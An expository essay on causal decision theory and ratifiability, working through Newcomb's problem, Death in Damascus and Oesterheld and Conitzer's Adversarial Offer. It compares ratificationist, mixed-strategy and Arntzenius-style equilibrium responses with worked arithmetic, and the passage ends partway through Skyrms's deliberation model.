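# Ratifiability and deliberation in causal decision theory: can a predictor still exploit the agent?

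## Causal decision theory and the seller who predicts your choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on facts the agent does not know. The standard method is to list the ways the world might be, assign a number (a utility) to each option's outcome in each of them, and average each option's utilities, weighted by the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The agent should take the option with the highest average. Causal decision theory is the version in which the average must depend on what an act would bring about, regardless of what else the act might be a sign of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing version among those who draw that distinction.

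Much of the trouble for causal decision theory comes from predictors, who forecast what an agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly before the agent chooses. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who uses such forecasts to fill boxes. A causal decision theorist will buy one of the boxes and, on average, lose money. Some defenders of the theory think it needs a further condition on when an agent may act, such as that the choice stays attractive once made or that deliberation has settled. Whether any such condition prevents the loss is a separate question, which takes some arithmetic to answer.

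### What an act causes and what it indicates

The causal formula, in the form that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave it in the early 1980s, starts from a list of states. Each state K is a full description of the things that matter to the outcome and that the agent's act cannot affect. The causal expected utility of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where the sum runs over all the states, P(K) is the agent's present credence in K, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when K holds. The act does not appear inside P(K). If a box already holds money or already holds none, the agent weighs both possibilities by how likely they seem now, and uses the same weights for every option.

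Evidential decision theory changes one term, valuing an act as V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K), where P(K | A) is the credence in K given that the agent does A. The act now counts as evidence about the state, and the agent looks for the act that would be the best news. Acts often help cause the outcomes they are evidence for, as studying does for passing an exam, and then the two theories agree. They can disagree when an act indicates a state without causing it. In the encyclopedia's simplest illustration of evidence without causation, a coin has an unknown bias, so heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but has no effect on it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus between the two theories after decades of debate.

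Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if she forecast that the agent would take both. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already made her forecast and either filled the opaque box or left it empty.

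| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. On the evidential formula, one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and both boxes are worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for this to hold. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts the threshold at 0.5005. For the causal theorist, let p be the credence that the million is there. One box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

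Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to end up richer. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor set out to reward an irrational choice, and that an agent who finds the boxes already filled can only choose what is best given their contents. That answer has held up well enough that Newcomb's problem alone has not settled the debate, which Neal says has lasted 57 years.

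### Death in Damascus and the unstable choice

In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist can ignore what his own leanings suggest about the prediction, because taking both boxes is better in every state. He can't do this when the best act depends on the state. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, illustrate this with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as planned. In their version, Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. The man knows all this and must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

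Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, follows the man's reasoning one stage at a time, and numbers make it easy to trace. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose the book is right nine times in ten for either city. Write q for the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book names Damascus, so

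U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8q  
U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If he begins at q = 0.2, expecting to stay put, Aleppo scores 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so he starts to think that he will go. If this raises q to 0.8, the scores swap, and he has as strong a reason to stay as he had to leave. All his new information is about himself, and it bears on the outcome because Death's book predicts his choices well.

The two cities tie at q = 0.5, but the problem does not depend on the symmetry of the story. Armendt remarks that one can add an incentive against travel. If the ride to Aleppo lowers utility by 0.1 units, the tie moves only to about q = 0.44, and each city still looks worse once the man becomes confident that he will be in it.

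### Ratifiability

Philosophers have a name for the property that both cities lack. Richard Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*, hoping to make evidential decision theory recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Informally, an option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that he has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gave the idea an exact form. First define the causal expected utility of an option B on the supposition of an option A:

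U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

The agent updates his credences about the states as if he were going to do A, then uses those credences to score B. The definition follows:

A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available option B.

This comparison includes the evidential value of A, since U(A | A) is the same sum as V(A). But evidential decision theory evaluates a rival option B using credences conditional on doing B, whereas the ratifiability test uses credences conditional on doing A. The test is therefore a causal comparison of the options from the standpoint of someone who has already decided to do A.

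Philosophers disagree slightly about what the agent supposes. For Jeffrey, he supposes that he has made a final decision to do A. For Paul Weirich and William Harper, he supposes that he does A, and for Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, he supposes that he has irrevocably chosen A. The difference matters when a decision might fail to produce the act, as when someone decides to drive through a flooded road but may not reach the other side. It can be ignored when the choice is between boxes on a table.

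In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an agent who supposes that he takes both boxes values taking both at $101,000 and taking one at $100,000, so taking both is ratifiable. If he supposes that he takes one, he values taking one at $900,000 and taking both at $901,000, so taking one is not ratifiable. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, Aleppo scores 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, and if he supposes that he stays, the scores are reversed. By contrast, Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards the agent for doing as predicted, with a prize of 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If the demon is never wrong, both acts are ratifiable, including the one with the smaller prize. According to the encyclopedia, it is an open problem what a rational agent should do when no option is ratifiable or when several are.

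### The Adversarial Offer

The man in Damascus has no safe option whatever he believes about rationality, which limits what his story can show against causal decision theory. Newcomb's problem has a similar limitation, since a causal theorist who expects the opaque box to be empty will refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which the agent could keep all his money by walking away, but causal decision theory still recommends a choice that gives some of it up.

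In the Adversarial Offer, a seller puts two boxes, B1 and B2, on sale at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about money and is neutral about risk. He has no coin or other chance device whose outcome the seller cannot foresee.

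If she predicted B1, then only B2 holds money. If she predicted B2, then only B1 does. And if she predicted that he would decline, both boxes are full. Net of the price, the buyer faces these payoffs:

| | Predicted: B1 | Predicted: B2 | Predicted: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No column has two empty boxes, and the proof that a causal decision theorist buys rests on that fact. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his credences that she predicted B1, B2 and neither. They sum to 1. B1 is full if she predicted B2 or neither, so his credence that B1 is full is p0 + p2. By the same reasoning his credence that B2 is full is p0 + p1. Add the two:

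(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0 ≥ 1

Two numbers that sum to at least 1 cannot both be below one half, so he must assign at least one box a probability of at least one half of holding $3. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and declining is worth $0, so he always buys a box. This holds whatever he believes about her prediction, as long as he accepts the rules of the game. For example, if he is 60% confident that she predicted B1, 30% that she predicted B2 and 10% that she predicted neither, then buying B1 has a causal expected utility of $0.20 and buying B2 has one of $1.10, so he buys B2. With other credences he might buy B1.

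An onlooker who knows the seller's record expects the buyer to lose money. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. The box's expected contents are therefore $0.75, and he pays $1 for it, so he loses $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory also values the purchase at −$0.25, and so recommends declining.

As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, the causal buyer accepts the onlooker's figures as soon as he has paid, because he then knows which box he took and therefore which box is probably empty. Before paying, he uses credences that do not yet include this news. A defender of the theory will say that he must leave it out, since it is about a prediction he can no longer influence, and at least one of the boxes in front of him contains $3. But he can foresee the news. He knows that he will buy a box, and that whichever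 one he buys will look like a bad purchase a second later.

The trick works even on a buyer who thinks carefully about his own tendencies. Suppose he is certain that he will buy and thinks he is equally likely to choose B1 or B2. If he also thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either one, and is sure that she did not expect him to decline, he believes each box is full with probability one half and worth exactly $0.50. The rules do not allow him to be more pessimistic than this about the better box, and buying still beats declining. The onlooker's figure for the same buyer at the same moment is still −$0.25.

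### Where the seller's errors fall

Oesterheld and Conitzer give the seller's accuracy but don't say what she predicted in the 25% of cases where she was wrong. The loss of $0.25 is the same either way, because if the buyer took B1 and she was wrong, she predicted either B2 or no purchase, and B1 is full in both cases. Other quantities, such as the value of the box he left behind, do depend on what she predicted, so calculating them requires an assumption. We assume that when she is wrong about someone who buys, she predicted that he would take the other box, and that when she is wrong about someone who declines, she predicted B1 or B2 with equal probability.

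One can now test each option for ratifiability. Given that the buyer takes B1, B2 is full with probability 0.75 and is worth 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. Given that he declines, each box is full with probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 and is worth $1.625.

| | Supposing he buys B1 | Supposing he buys B2 | Supposing he declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of B1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $1.625 |
| Value of B2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $1.625 |
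| Value of declining | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An option is ratifiable if it has the highest figure in the column calculated on the supposition that the buyer will choose it. None of the three options is ratifiable. Declining is the only one that cannot lose money, but a buyer convinced that he will decline has excellent reason to think both boxes are full. Other conventions change the sizes of the gaps but not this result. For instance, if the seller's only mistake about people who buy a box were to predict that they would decline, the box they left behind would be certain to hold $3, and they would regret the purchase more.

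The 75% figure also has to hold whichever option the buyer takes and whatever he learns about himself while deliberating. Neal includes both conditions in his statement of Newcomb's problem, where they are fairly easy to accept. They are harder to accept when the seller has to predict a buyer who has changed his mind many times.

### How good the seller has to be

The buyer pays $1 for a box that contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly. If the seller is right with probability r, the buyer gains an average of 3(1 − r) − 1 dollars, or 2 − 3r. With these boxes at these prices, the seller therefore profits on average only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. She makes an average of $0.10 per sale if she is right 70% of the time, and loses an average of $0.20 if she is right 60% of the time.

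But the seller can change the prize to M dollars in each box she fills. The causal buyer will then always expect a net gain of at least M/2 − 1 from some box, which is positive when M is above $2. The onlooker expects him to end up with M(1 − r) − 1, which is negative when M is below 1/(1 − r). Any prize between these two bounds gives her a buyer and an expected profit. If her accuracy r is 1/2 + e, the upper bound is 2/(1 − 2e) dollars, which is the result in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. This is above $2 whenever e is above zero, so such a prize exists whenever she predicts better than chance.

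| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Least value of the better box to the causal buyer | His average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.05 | −$0.055 |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.25 | $0.125 | −$0.10 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 | −$0.40 |

The $3 prize in the original offer is larger than the seller needs. With 75% accuracy and a prize of $2.01, the causal buyer would still buy, and he would lose almost $0.50 per purchase on average.

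One half is also what the seller would score with no skill at all, by guessing at random between B1 and B2, given that a causal decision theorist always buys one of them. So any edge over guessing is enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer think such an edge quite ordinary. They cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with much the same structure, and that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds against people. They also consider a buyer who is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. She could then predict him perfectly, and every sale would be a sure loss. (They get a sure loss from an imperfect predictor too, with a two-day version in which the buyer pays in advance to avoid the offer.)

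### Four ways out

The most direct escape is to decline. Evidential decision theorists already do this, but they also take one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal theorists regard as a mistake. It is harder to decline the seller's offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch one way to do both. Suppose the buyer has a range of credences, with B1 probably empty at one end and B2 probably empty at the other, and judges each option by the credences that are worst for it. If the chance that a given box is full can be as low as 0.25, each purchase scores −$0.25 and the buyer declines. The buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on any credences. The proof that some box looks worth $0.50 does not apply to this buyer, since it assumes a single set of credences.

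The buyer could also mix, letting a chance device choose the box. If he tosses a fair coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee, and the seller has filled one of the two boxes, the buyer gets the full one half the time and gains $0.50 on average. The original offer excludes such a device for this reason. Neal doubts that it can be excluded so easily. He argues that in a related two-stage version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who keeps reversing his choice on causal grounds ends up choosing more or less at random without ever having decided to, so a ban on randomizing amounts to a ban on using the theory. He suggests investigating whether the same argument shows that the Adversarial Offer cannot be realized. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who foresees that the buyer will toss a coin can leave both boxes empty.

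The third possibility is to settle on a ratifiable option, but the bare offer has none, as the table of suppositions shows. Adding the unpredictable coin creates one. If we suppose that the buyer tosses it and that the seller is equally likely to have filled either box, then B1, B2 and the toss are each worth $0.50, so the buyer has no reason to wish he had chosen differently. Without the coin, a theorist who cares about stability has to settle for less than full ratifiability, either by ranking options by how unstable they are or by accepting whatever an agent does once his deliberation has reached equilibrium.

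Last, the buyer might irrevocably commit in advance to what he will do when the boxes arrive. If he can do so before the seller makes her prediction, and she predicts committed buyers with the same 75% accuracy, then his commitment causally influences what she puts in the boxes. Causal decision theory then values a commitment to buy B1 at −$0.25 and a commitment to decline at $0, so he commits to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he cannot do this, reasoning that people cannot simply commit themselves to whatever course of action they like.

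## The view that only ratifiable options may be chosen

Ratificationists hold that an agent may choose only a ratifiable option, one that still looks best assuming he has chosen it. A buyer who takes one of the seller's boxes can foresee that he will soon wish he had taken the other, and ratificationists count this as a reason against buying. The view was first proposed to fix a problem with evidential decision theory, and causal theorists adopted it when that fix ran into difficulties.

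### Jeffrey's rule and what went wrong with it

Jeffrey advised choosing for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", a phrase from his 1983 edition that Halpern (2018) quotes in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*. This advice relies on treating a decision and the act that follows it as separate events. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent has finally decided to take one box, and that the prediction tracks his decision. He is then 90% confident of the million whichever act he performs, so he would rather take both boxes, and only the decision to take both is ratifiable. An evidential theorist who follows the rule therefore takes both boxes without having to mention causes.

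The argument works only if, once the agent has decided, his act gives no further evidence about the prediction. Skyrms points out that this condition can fail when the agent isn't certain to carry out his decision. Suppose he has decided to take one box but might still take both, and the predictor would have foreseen that lapse. Lapsing is then evidence that the opaque box is empty. If he is 90% confident that the box holds the million given that he follows through, and 10% confident given that he lapses, the expected payoffs are again $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so taking one box is ratifiable. Jeffrey's own book reported a case of this sort from Bas van Fraassen, about a prisoner whose accomplice is his clone.

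Jeffrey eventually gave up the proposal. In the later text *Decision*, he writes that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and questions whether Newcomb's problem is a decision at all. He objects that the agent knows too much. If the agent is 90% confident that the prediction matches his act, whichever act that is, and 90% confident that his act matches the prediction, whichever prediction that is, his credence that he will take both boxes must be exactly one half. That credence cannot change during deliberation unless one of the other figures changes too. For Jeffrey, such an agent is finding out what he will do rather than choosing it. The same objection would presumably apply to many versions of the Adversarial Offer, though it would not recover the dollar the buyer paid.

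*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), by Joyce, defends ratificationism against Jeffrey's worries, but the ratificationist arguments that work presuppose causal decision theory, a presupposition Jeffrey had hoped to avoid.

### The causal rule

In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel surveys the replies to Newcomb's problem and distinguishes conservative revisions, which try to get the causal answers while keeping the spirit of evidential decision theory, from the radical claim that only a causal theory gets every such case right. Jeffrey's rule was a conservative revision. Harper (1986) built the causal version in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*. Under his rule, the agent first discards every option that is not ratifiable, then chooses the remaining option with the highest causal expected utility on his present credences. Sobel had proposed a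 predecessor of this rule in 1983.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, agrees with Harper that the test should be causal but disagrees about how to choose when several options pass. In the nice demon case, both acts are ratifiable, but the first pays only 1 if predicted, while the second pays 2. An agent who is 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so under Harper's rule he chooses the first act, which has the smaller prize. Weirich objects that those credences are out of date once the agent decides, because he can then infer the demon's prediction from his decision. Weirich would instead value each ratifiable option on the supposition that it is chosen, which gives 1 and 2.

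Harper argues that regret a moment in the future counts against an act now because committing to an unratifiable option produces evidence that the commitment is irrational. The agent doesn't have to wait for this evidence, because he can already work out what it will be. Joyce similarly describes the apparent defect as putting oneself in a position from which it seems foolish to go through with one's own choice.

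Skyrms adds an argument from self-knowledge. Skyrms proves that an agent who knows that he will maximize causal expected utility, and knows how he will break any tie, must be certain that he will choose a ratifiable option. The seller's buyer has no ratifiable option, so he cannot know both things about himself. Suppose he knew that he would maximize and that he would break a tie in favour of B1, and concluded that he would buy B1. He would then think B1 probably empty and prefer B2, so his conclusion would be false.

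There is also a financial argument, and it follows directly from the definition. Let A be a ratifiable option in a single choice where declining costs nothing and pays nothing. Then

U(A | A) ≥ U(decline | A) = $0

and U(A | A) is the same figure as V(A), the average result that an informed onlooker expects from A. So no ratifiable option can lose money on average. A seller can profit only from someone who takes an unratifiable one, and a buyer who never does so is safe from every offer of this kind. The difficulty is that he may have nothing left to choose.

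### Why all three options fail

In the table of suppositions for the Adversarial Offer, each option failed when we assumed a particular pattern in the seller's errors. The proof holds without that assumption.

If the buyer takes B1, that box is worth −$0.25, whichever wrong predictions the seller tends to make. B2 is full with probability at least 0.75, since it is also full if the seller wrongly expected the buyer to decline. B2 is therefore worth at least $1.25, and the buyer would prefer it, so buying B1 is not ratifiable. Buying B2 is not ratifiable for the same reason.

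Declining is the only option that makes it likely, by the buyer's own estimate, that he is passing up a bargain. If he declines, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes, so buying either box has an expected value of at least $1.25, compared with $0 for declining.

The seller can't create a ratifiable option by adjusting her terms, either. If the predictions have accuracy r and the prize is M dollars, someone who supposes that he buys one box expects to gain at least (2r − 1)M by switching to the other, and someone who supposes that he declines expects to gain at least rM − 1 by buying. Both figures are positive whenever r is above one half and M is above $2, which are the conditions under which the seller can make money at all.

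### Adding a coin

Harper is not alarmed by the shortage of ratifiable options, because the same problem arises in game theory, where mixed acts solve it. In his treatment of Death in Damascus, he assumes that Death can predict which mixed act the man chooses but not the outcome of the chance device. One can make the same assumption about the seller.

Let the device pick B1 with probability x and B2 otherwise. We need the buyer's credences about the boxes on the supposition that he uses it. A natural proposal, which Halpern adopts while noting that it is a substantial assumption, is to average the credences for the two pure acts, with the device's own probabilities as weights. This gives

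P(B1 full | x) = 0.25x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.75 − 0.5x  
P(B2 full | x) = 0.75x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 + 0.5x

and the values follow by multiplying by $3 and subtracting the price.

| Chance that the device picks B1 | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of the mixed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 60% | $0.35 | $0.65 | $0.47 |
| 80% | $0.05 | $0.95 | $0.23 |
| 100% | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |

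At 50%, no option is better than the mixed act, so it is ratifiable. At any other setting, the box the device is less likely to pick is better than the device. A device that sometimes declines is not ratifiable either, since at least one box is always worth $0.50 or more. The fair coin is therefore the only ratifiable option, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, and it earns the buyer $0.50 on average. The buyer also does not regret using the coin after it lands. If it picks B1, he has learned nothing about the seller's prediction, because she could not foresee the toss, and B1 and B2 are still worth $0.50 each.

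Without the ratifiability requirement, causal decision theory never requires the coin toss. An agent with even credences is indifferent between B1, B2 and the toss, and an agent with other credences prefers a box. The earlier buyer, with credences of 60, 30 and 10% that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither, valued B2 at $1.10 and would value the toss at only $0.65. Under Harper's rule he must still toss, because the rule excludes B2 before the options are compared. Harper calls this exclusion the radical element in his proposal. Here it is worth $0.75 per offer, because the buyer gains $0.50 instead of losing $0.25.

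Small asymmetries between the boxes do not change the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a version in which B1 always contains an extra cent. An ordinary causal theorist with even credences would buy B1, because its expected gain is $0.51 and B2's is $0.50. The ratificationist adjusts the device to pick B1 about 50.3% of the time, which makes the two boxes worth the same again.

Whether the mixed act is ratifiable depends on what the toss indicates about the boxes. Joyce warns that it need not be ratifiable if choosing to randomize does not change the agent's credences about the states. The buyer with the 60, 30 and 10% credences would be in this position if he thought the toss irrelevant to the seller's prediction. Supposing that he tosses, he would still value B2 at $1.10, and he would wish he had just bought it.

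### When there is no coin

Without an unpredictable device, the ratificationist has to say what follows when no option is ratifiable. Joyce distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the principle against regret. On the strong form, an agent may never choose what he knows he will regret choosing. On the weak form, he may not do so if he has an alternative he would not regret.

The strong form turns the Adversarial Offer into a dilemma in which whatever the buyer does is irrational. He can't escape by doing nothing, because that counts as declining, which the principle forbids as firmly as it forbids buying. The principle also gives him no reason to prefer a certain $0 to an average loss of $0.25. Harper's view is slightly weaker. He regards cases without a ratifiable act as "genuinely pathological" and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation in them. Neither form recommends buying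 a box, so the theory isn't to blame for the buyer's losses, but whether he loses money then depends on his habits or whims.

If the buyer adopts the weak form, the principle doesn't apply here and he needs another rule. Skyrms suggests that a deliberator who sees that nothing is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even if he will regret it. Joyce likewise holds that causal decision theory can give the correct answer when the agent is sure to regret whatever he does. But if the buyer maximizes current expected utility, he buys a box and loses $0.25 on average, just as he would under causal decision theory without the ratifiability test.

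The weak form can also lose the agent money when it does apply. In a shell game that Skyrms devised, a very reliable predictor puts money under three shells according to which one she expects the agent to pick. If she expects the first, she puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If she expects the second, she puts $10 there and $100 under the third. If she expects the third, she puts $20 there and $200 under the second. Only the first shell is ratifiable, so an agent without a coin must settle for 10 cents when he could be practically certain of $20 by picking the third. Harper replies that the agent can do better with a mixed act. On the same averaging assumption as before, a device that picks the second shell two times in three and the third otherwise is ratifiable and worth about $73. Weirich accepts this but wants a rule for the agent who has no such device, perhaps because his world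 is deterministic, and thinks that taking the $20 is plainly the right choice for him.

Weirich's own rule readmits an option that fails the ratifiability test if switching away from it eventually leads back to it. Option A opposes option B if A looks better than B on the supposition that the agent chooses B, and no series of switches leads from A back to B. Each switch must be to an option that looks at least as good as the current one, on the supposition that the agent chooses the current one. The agent discards every opposed option and chooses the remaining option with the highest value on the supposition that he chooses it.

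In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who supposes that he declines would rather buy B1. But if he supposes that he buys B1, he would rather decline, since declining is worth $0 and B1 is worth −$0.25, so there is a path back. Similar paths connect all the options, so none is ruled out. Each box is worth −$0.25 on the supposition that he buys it, and declining is worth $0 on the supposition that he declines, so under Weirich's rule he should decline. In Newcomb's problem, the rule still requires taking both boxes, because an agent who supposes that he takes one would switch to both, and there is no path back to taking one.

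This is the combination the causal theorist wanted, and it generalizes. If declining is free and nothing opposes it, the rule picks something worth at least $0. If another option opposes declining, that option has no path back to declining, so it must be worth more than $0 on the supposition that it is chosen. The same holds for any option that opposes that one, and so on until the series ends in an option that nothing opposes.

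However, the result depends on a detail in the definition of a path. A buyer who supposes that he has B1 would gain more by switching to B2 than by declining. If each step of a path had to go to the best available option, he would circle between the two boxes and never return to declining. Declining would then be ruled out, and he would have to buy a box. Weirich's looser definition also allows a step to the second-best option, which saves the buyer his money, but someone who doubts that declining is rational will want to know why such a step should count in favour of declining.

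In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz gives such a doubter an argument. An agent must choose between a black box and a white box, whose contents depend on what a nearly perfect predictor expected her to choose. If the predictor expected black, the black box holds $2 and the white box a million. If the predictor expected white, the black box holds $1,000 and the white box $1. Evidential decision theory recommends black, because a nearly certain $2 is better than a nearly certain $1, and Weirich's rule agrees. Schwarz objects that an agent reaching for the black box is practically certain that the white one holds a million, and knows that reaching for it would not make the money disappear. He thinks taking the black box is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A buyer who declines the seller's offer is in much the same position, with less money at stake.

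### Can a rational agent always randomize?

Schwarz's solution is that the agent always has a mixed option. Strictly speaking, he suggests, an agent chooses between states of mind, which include remaining undecided to some degree as well as deciding on an act. If so, being equally inclined towards B1 and B2 is itself an option, and it can be ratifiable when neither purchase is. Harper had made a related point about the man in Damascus. If the man's reasoning always brings him back to even odds, and he then has to move, he is himself acting as a chance device and needs no coin.

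On this view, if a buyer has no ratifiable option, either he is less than ideally rational or the description of his options is wrong. Schwarz is not fully convinced. He asks what the agent should do if he will be severely punished for indecision, or if he simply dislikes leaving things open.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have a more basic objection. They want a theory that also guides agents who expect to be somewhat predictable, such as the computer program whose source code the seller has. Telling such an agent to be unpredictable doesn't help if he can't be, and indecision alone doesn't make him unpredictable. A buyer may be perfectly balanced between the boxes and still settle ties alphabetically. He then buys B1, and a seller who knows his habit leaves that box empty. The ratificationist reply works only if the seller can't predict how the buyer will end his indecision, and that depends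 on her abilities as well as on his rationality.

Halpern's paper shows that the reply needs two assumptions. He proves that a finite decision problem always has a ratifiable act, possibly mixed, if randomizing is free and the credences on the supposition of a mixed act are the weighted average used above. The proof closely follows the standard one for equilibria in games. If either condition fails, a ratifiable act is no longer guaranteed. Suppose that the effort of tossing the coin is as bad for the buyer as losing one cent. On the supposition that he tosses, each box is worth $0.50 and the toss $0.49, so he would rather have picked a box. The toss is therefore no longer ratifiable, even though it still earns $0.49 on average and no other option earns anything. Harper could call this case pathological too, but Halpern sees nothing pathological about randomizing taking a little mental effort.

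The averaging condition can fail if the seller reacts to a toss she foresees, for instance by leaving both boxes empty. A ratificationist could answer that the buyer should be able to hide even the fact that he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that someone who assumes that much might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems are possible or relevant.

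## Arntzenius: credences about one's own act must be in equilibrium

Without an unpredictable coin, the ratificationist has no permissible option in the Adversarial Offer. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a theory that gives every agent with finitely many options at least one rational state, whether or not a coin is available. It requires the agent's credences about which act he will perform to be ones that further reflection would not change. For the buyer, this means a credence of one half in buying each box. He still loses money, and Arntzenius has to address this loss.

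### The "no regrets" maxim

The maxim comes from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". Arntzenius takes it to mean that a rational person can't foresee regretting her own decisions. He makes part of this precise with a principle he calls Desire Reflection, which says that an option's desirability now should equal the desirability one now expects it to have later. He needs only a weak version, on which learning new evidence should never by itself make the two differ. If a friend shares your values and starting beliefs, has learned something you haven't, and may only advise you what to do, you should take the advice. Arntzenius thinks you should trust your better-informed future self in the same way.

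Evidential decision theory violates the weak principle. In Arntzenius's small version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take a closed box that may contain $10, either alone or with a box containing $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The closed box alone is worth $9 to her and both boxes are worth $2, so she types her choice of one box into a computer. Before the computer carries out her choice, someone shows her the contents, and by then she isn't quite sure what she typed. Whatever she sees, she will value taking both boxes at $1 more than taking one, and she knew this beforehand. Causal decision theory satisfies the principle because it values acts using unconditional credences about the states, and a rational agent's present credence in a state equals the credence she expects to have later.

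Passing this test doesn't rule out regret. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy B1 or B2, and values B1 at $0.50. If he learns that he will buy B1, its value to him falls to −$0.25. If he learns that he will buy B2, the value of B1 rises to $1.25. The average is $0.50, as Desire Reflection requires, but whichever box he buys, he values it at −$0.25 once he learns that he will buy it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, therefore treats Arntzenius's complaint about unstable choices as a separate application of the maxim.

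### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius illustrates the complaint with a case adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0. He is 1% confident that he is a psychopath, but he would be 90% confident if he pushed and sure he was not one if he didn't.

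On his present credences, pushing has a causal expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so he should push according to causal decision theory. Once he is certain that he will push, its expected utility falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80 by mistake.) He then prefers not to push. But if he becomes certain that he won't push, he is also certain that he is not a psychopath, and the expected utility of pushing rises to 10.

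Some philosophers find it obvious that Johnny shouldn't push. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about this and can imagine a causal theorist insisting that Johnny should push, because pushing doesn't make anyone a psychopath. He objects instead that Johnny will regret either decision as soon as he has made it, which doesn't happen to a causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

There is a middle position in which Johnny has no reason to change his mind. Let q be his credence that he will push. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9q, so

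U(push) = −100 × 0.9q + 10 × (1 − 0.9q) = 10 − 99q

This equals 0, the value of not pushing, when q = 10/99, or about 0.101. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, or about 0.091. The published paper gives 10/110 and 9/110, but these can't be right, because pushing would still be worth 1 and Johnny would have reason to become more confident that he will push. The correction doesn't affect Arntzenius's argument.

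### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Arntzenius describes his theory as mostly an exposition of work by Skyrms, whose book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deliberation as a gradual change in the agent's credences about his own acts. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent calculates the causal expected utility of every act, using his current credences about the states.
2. He calculates the status quo, which is the average of those utilities, each weighted by his credence that he will perform the act.
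3. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will perform acts whose utility is above the status quo.
4. He revises his credences about the states to fit, since what he is likely to do is evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

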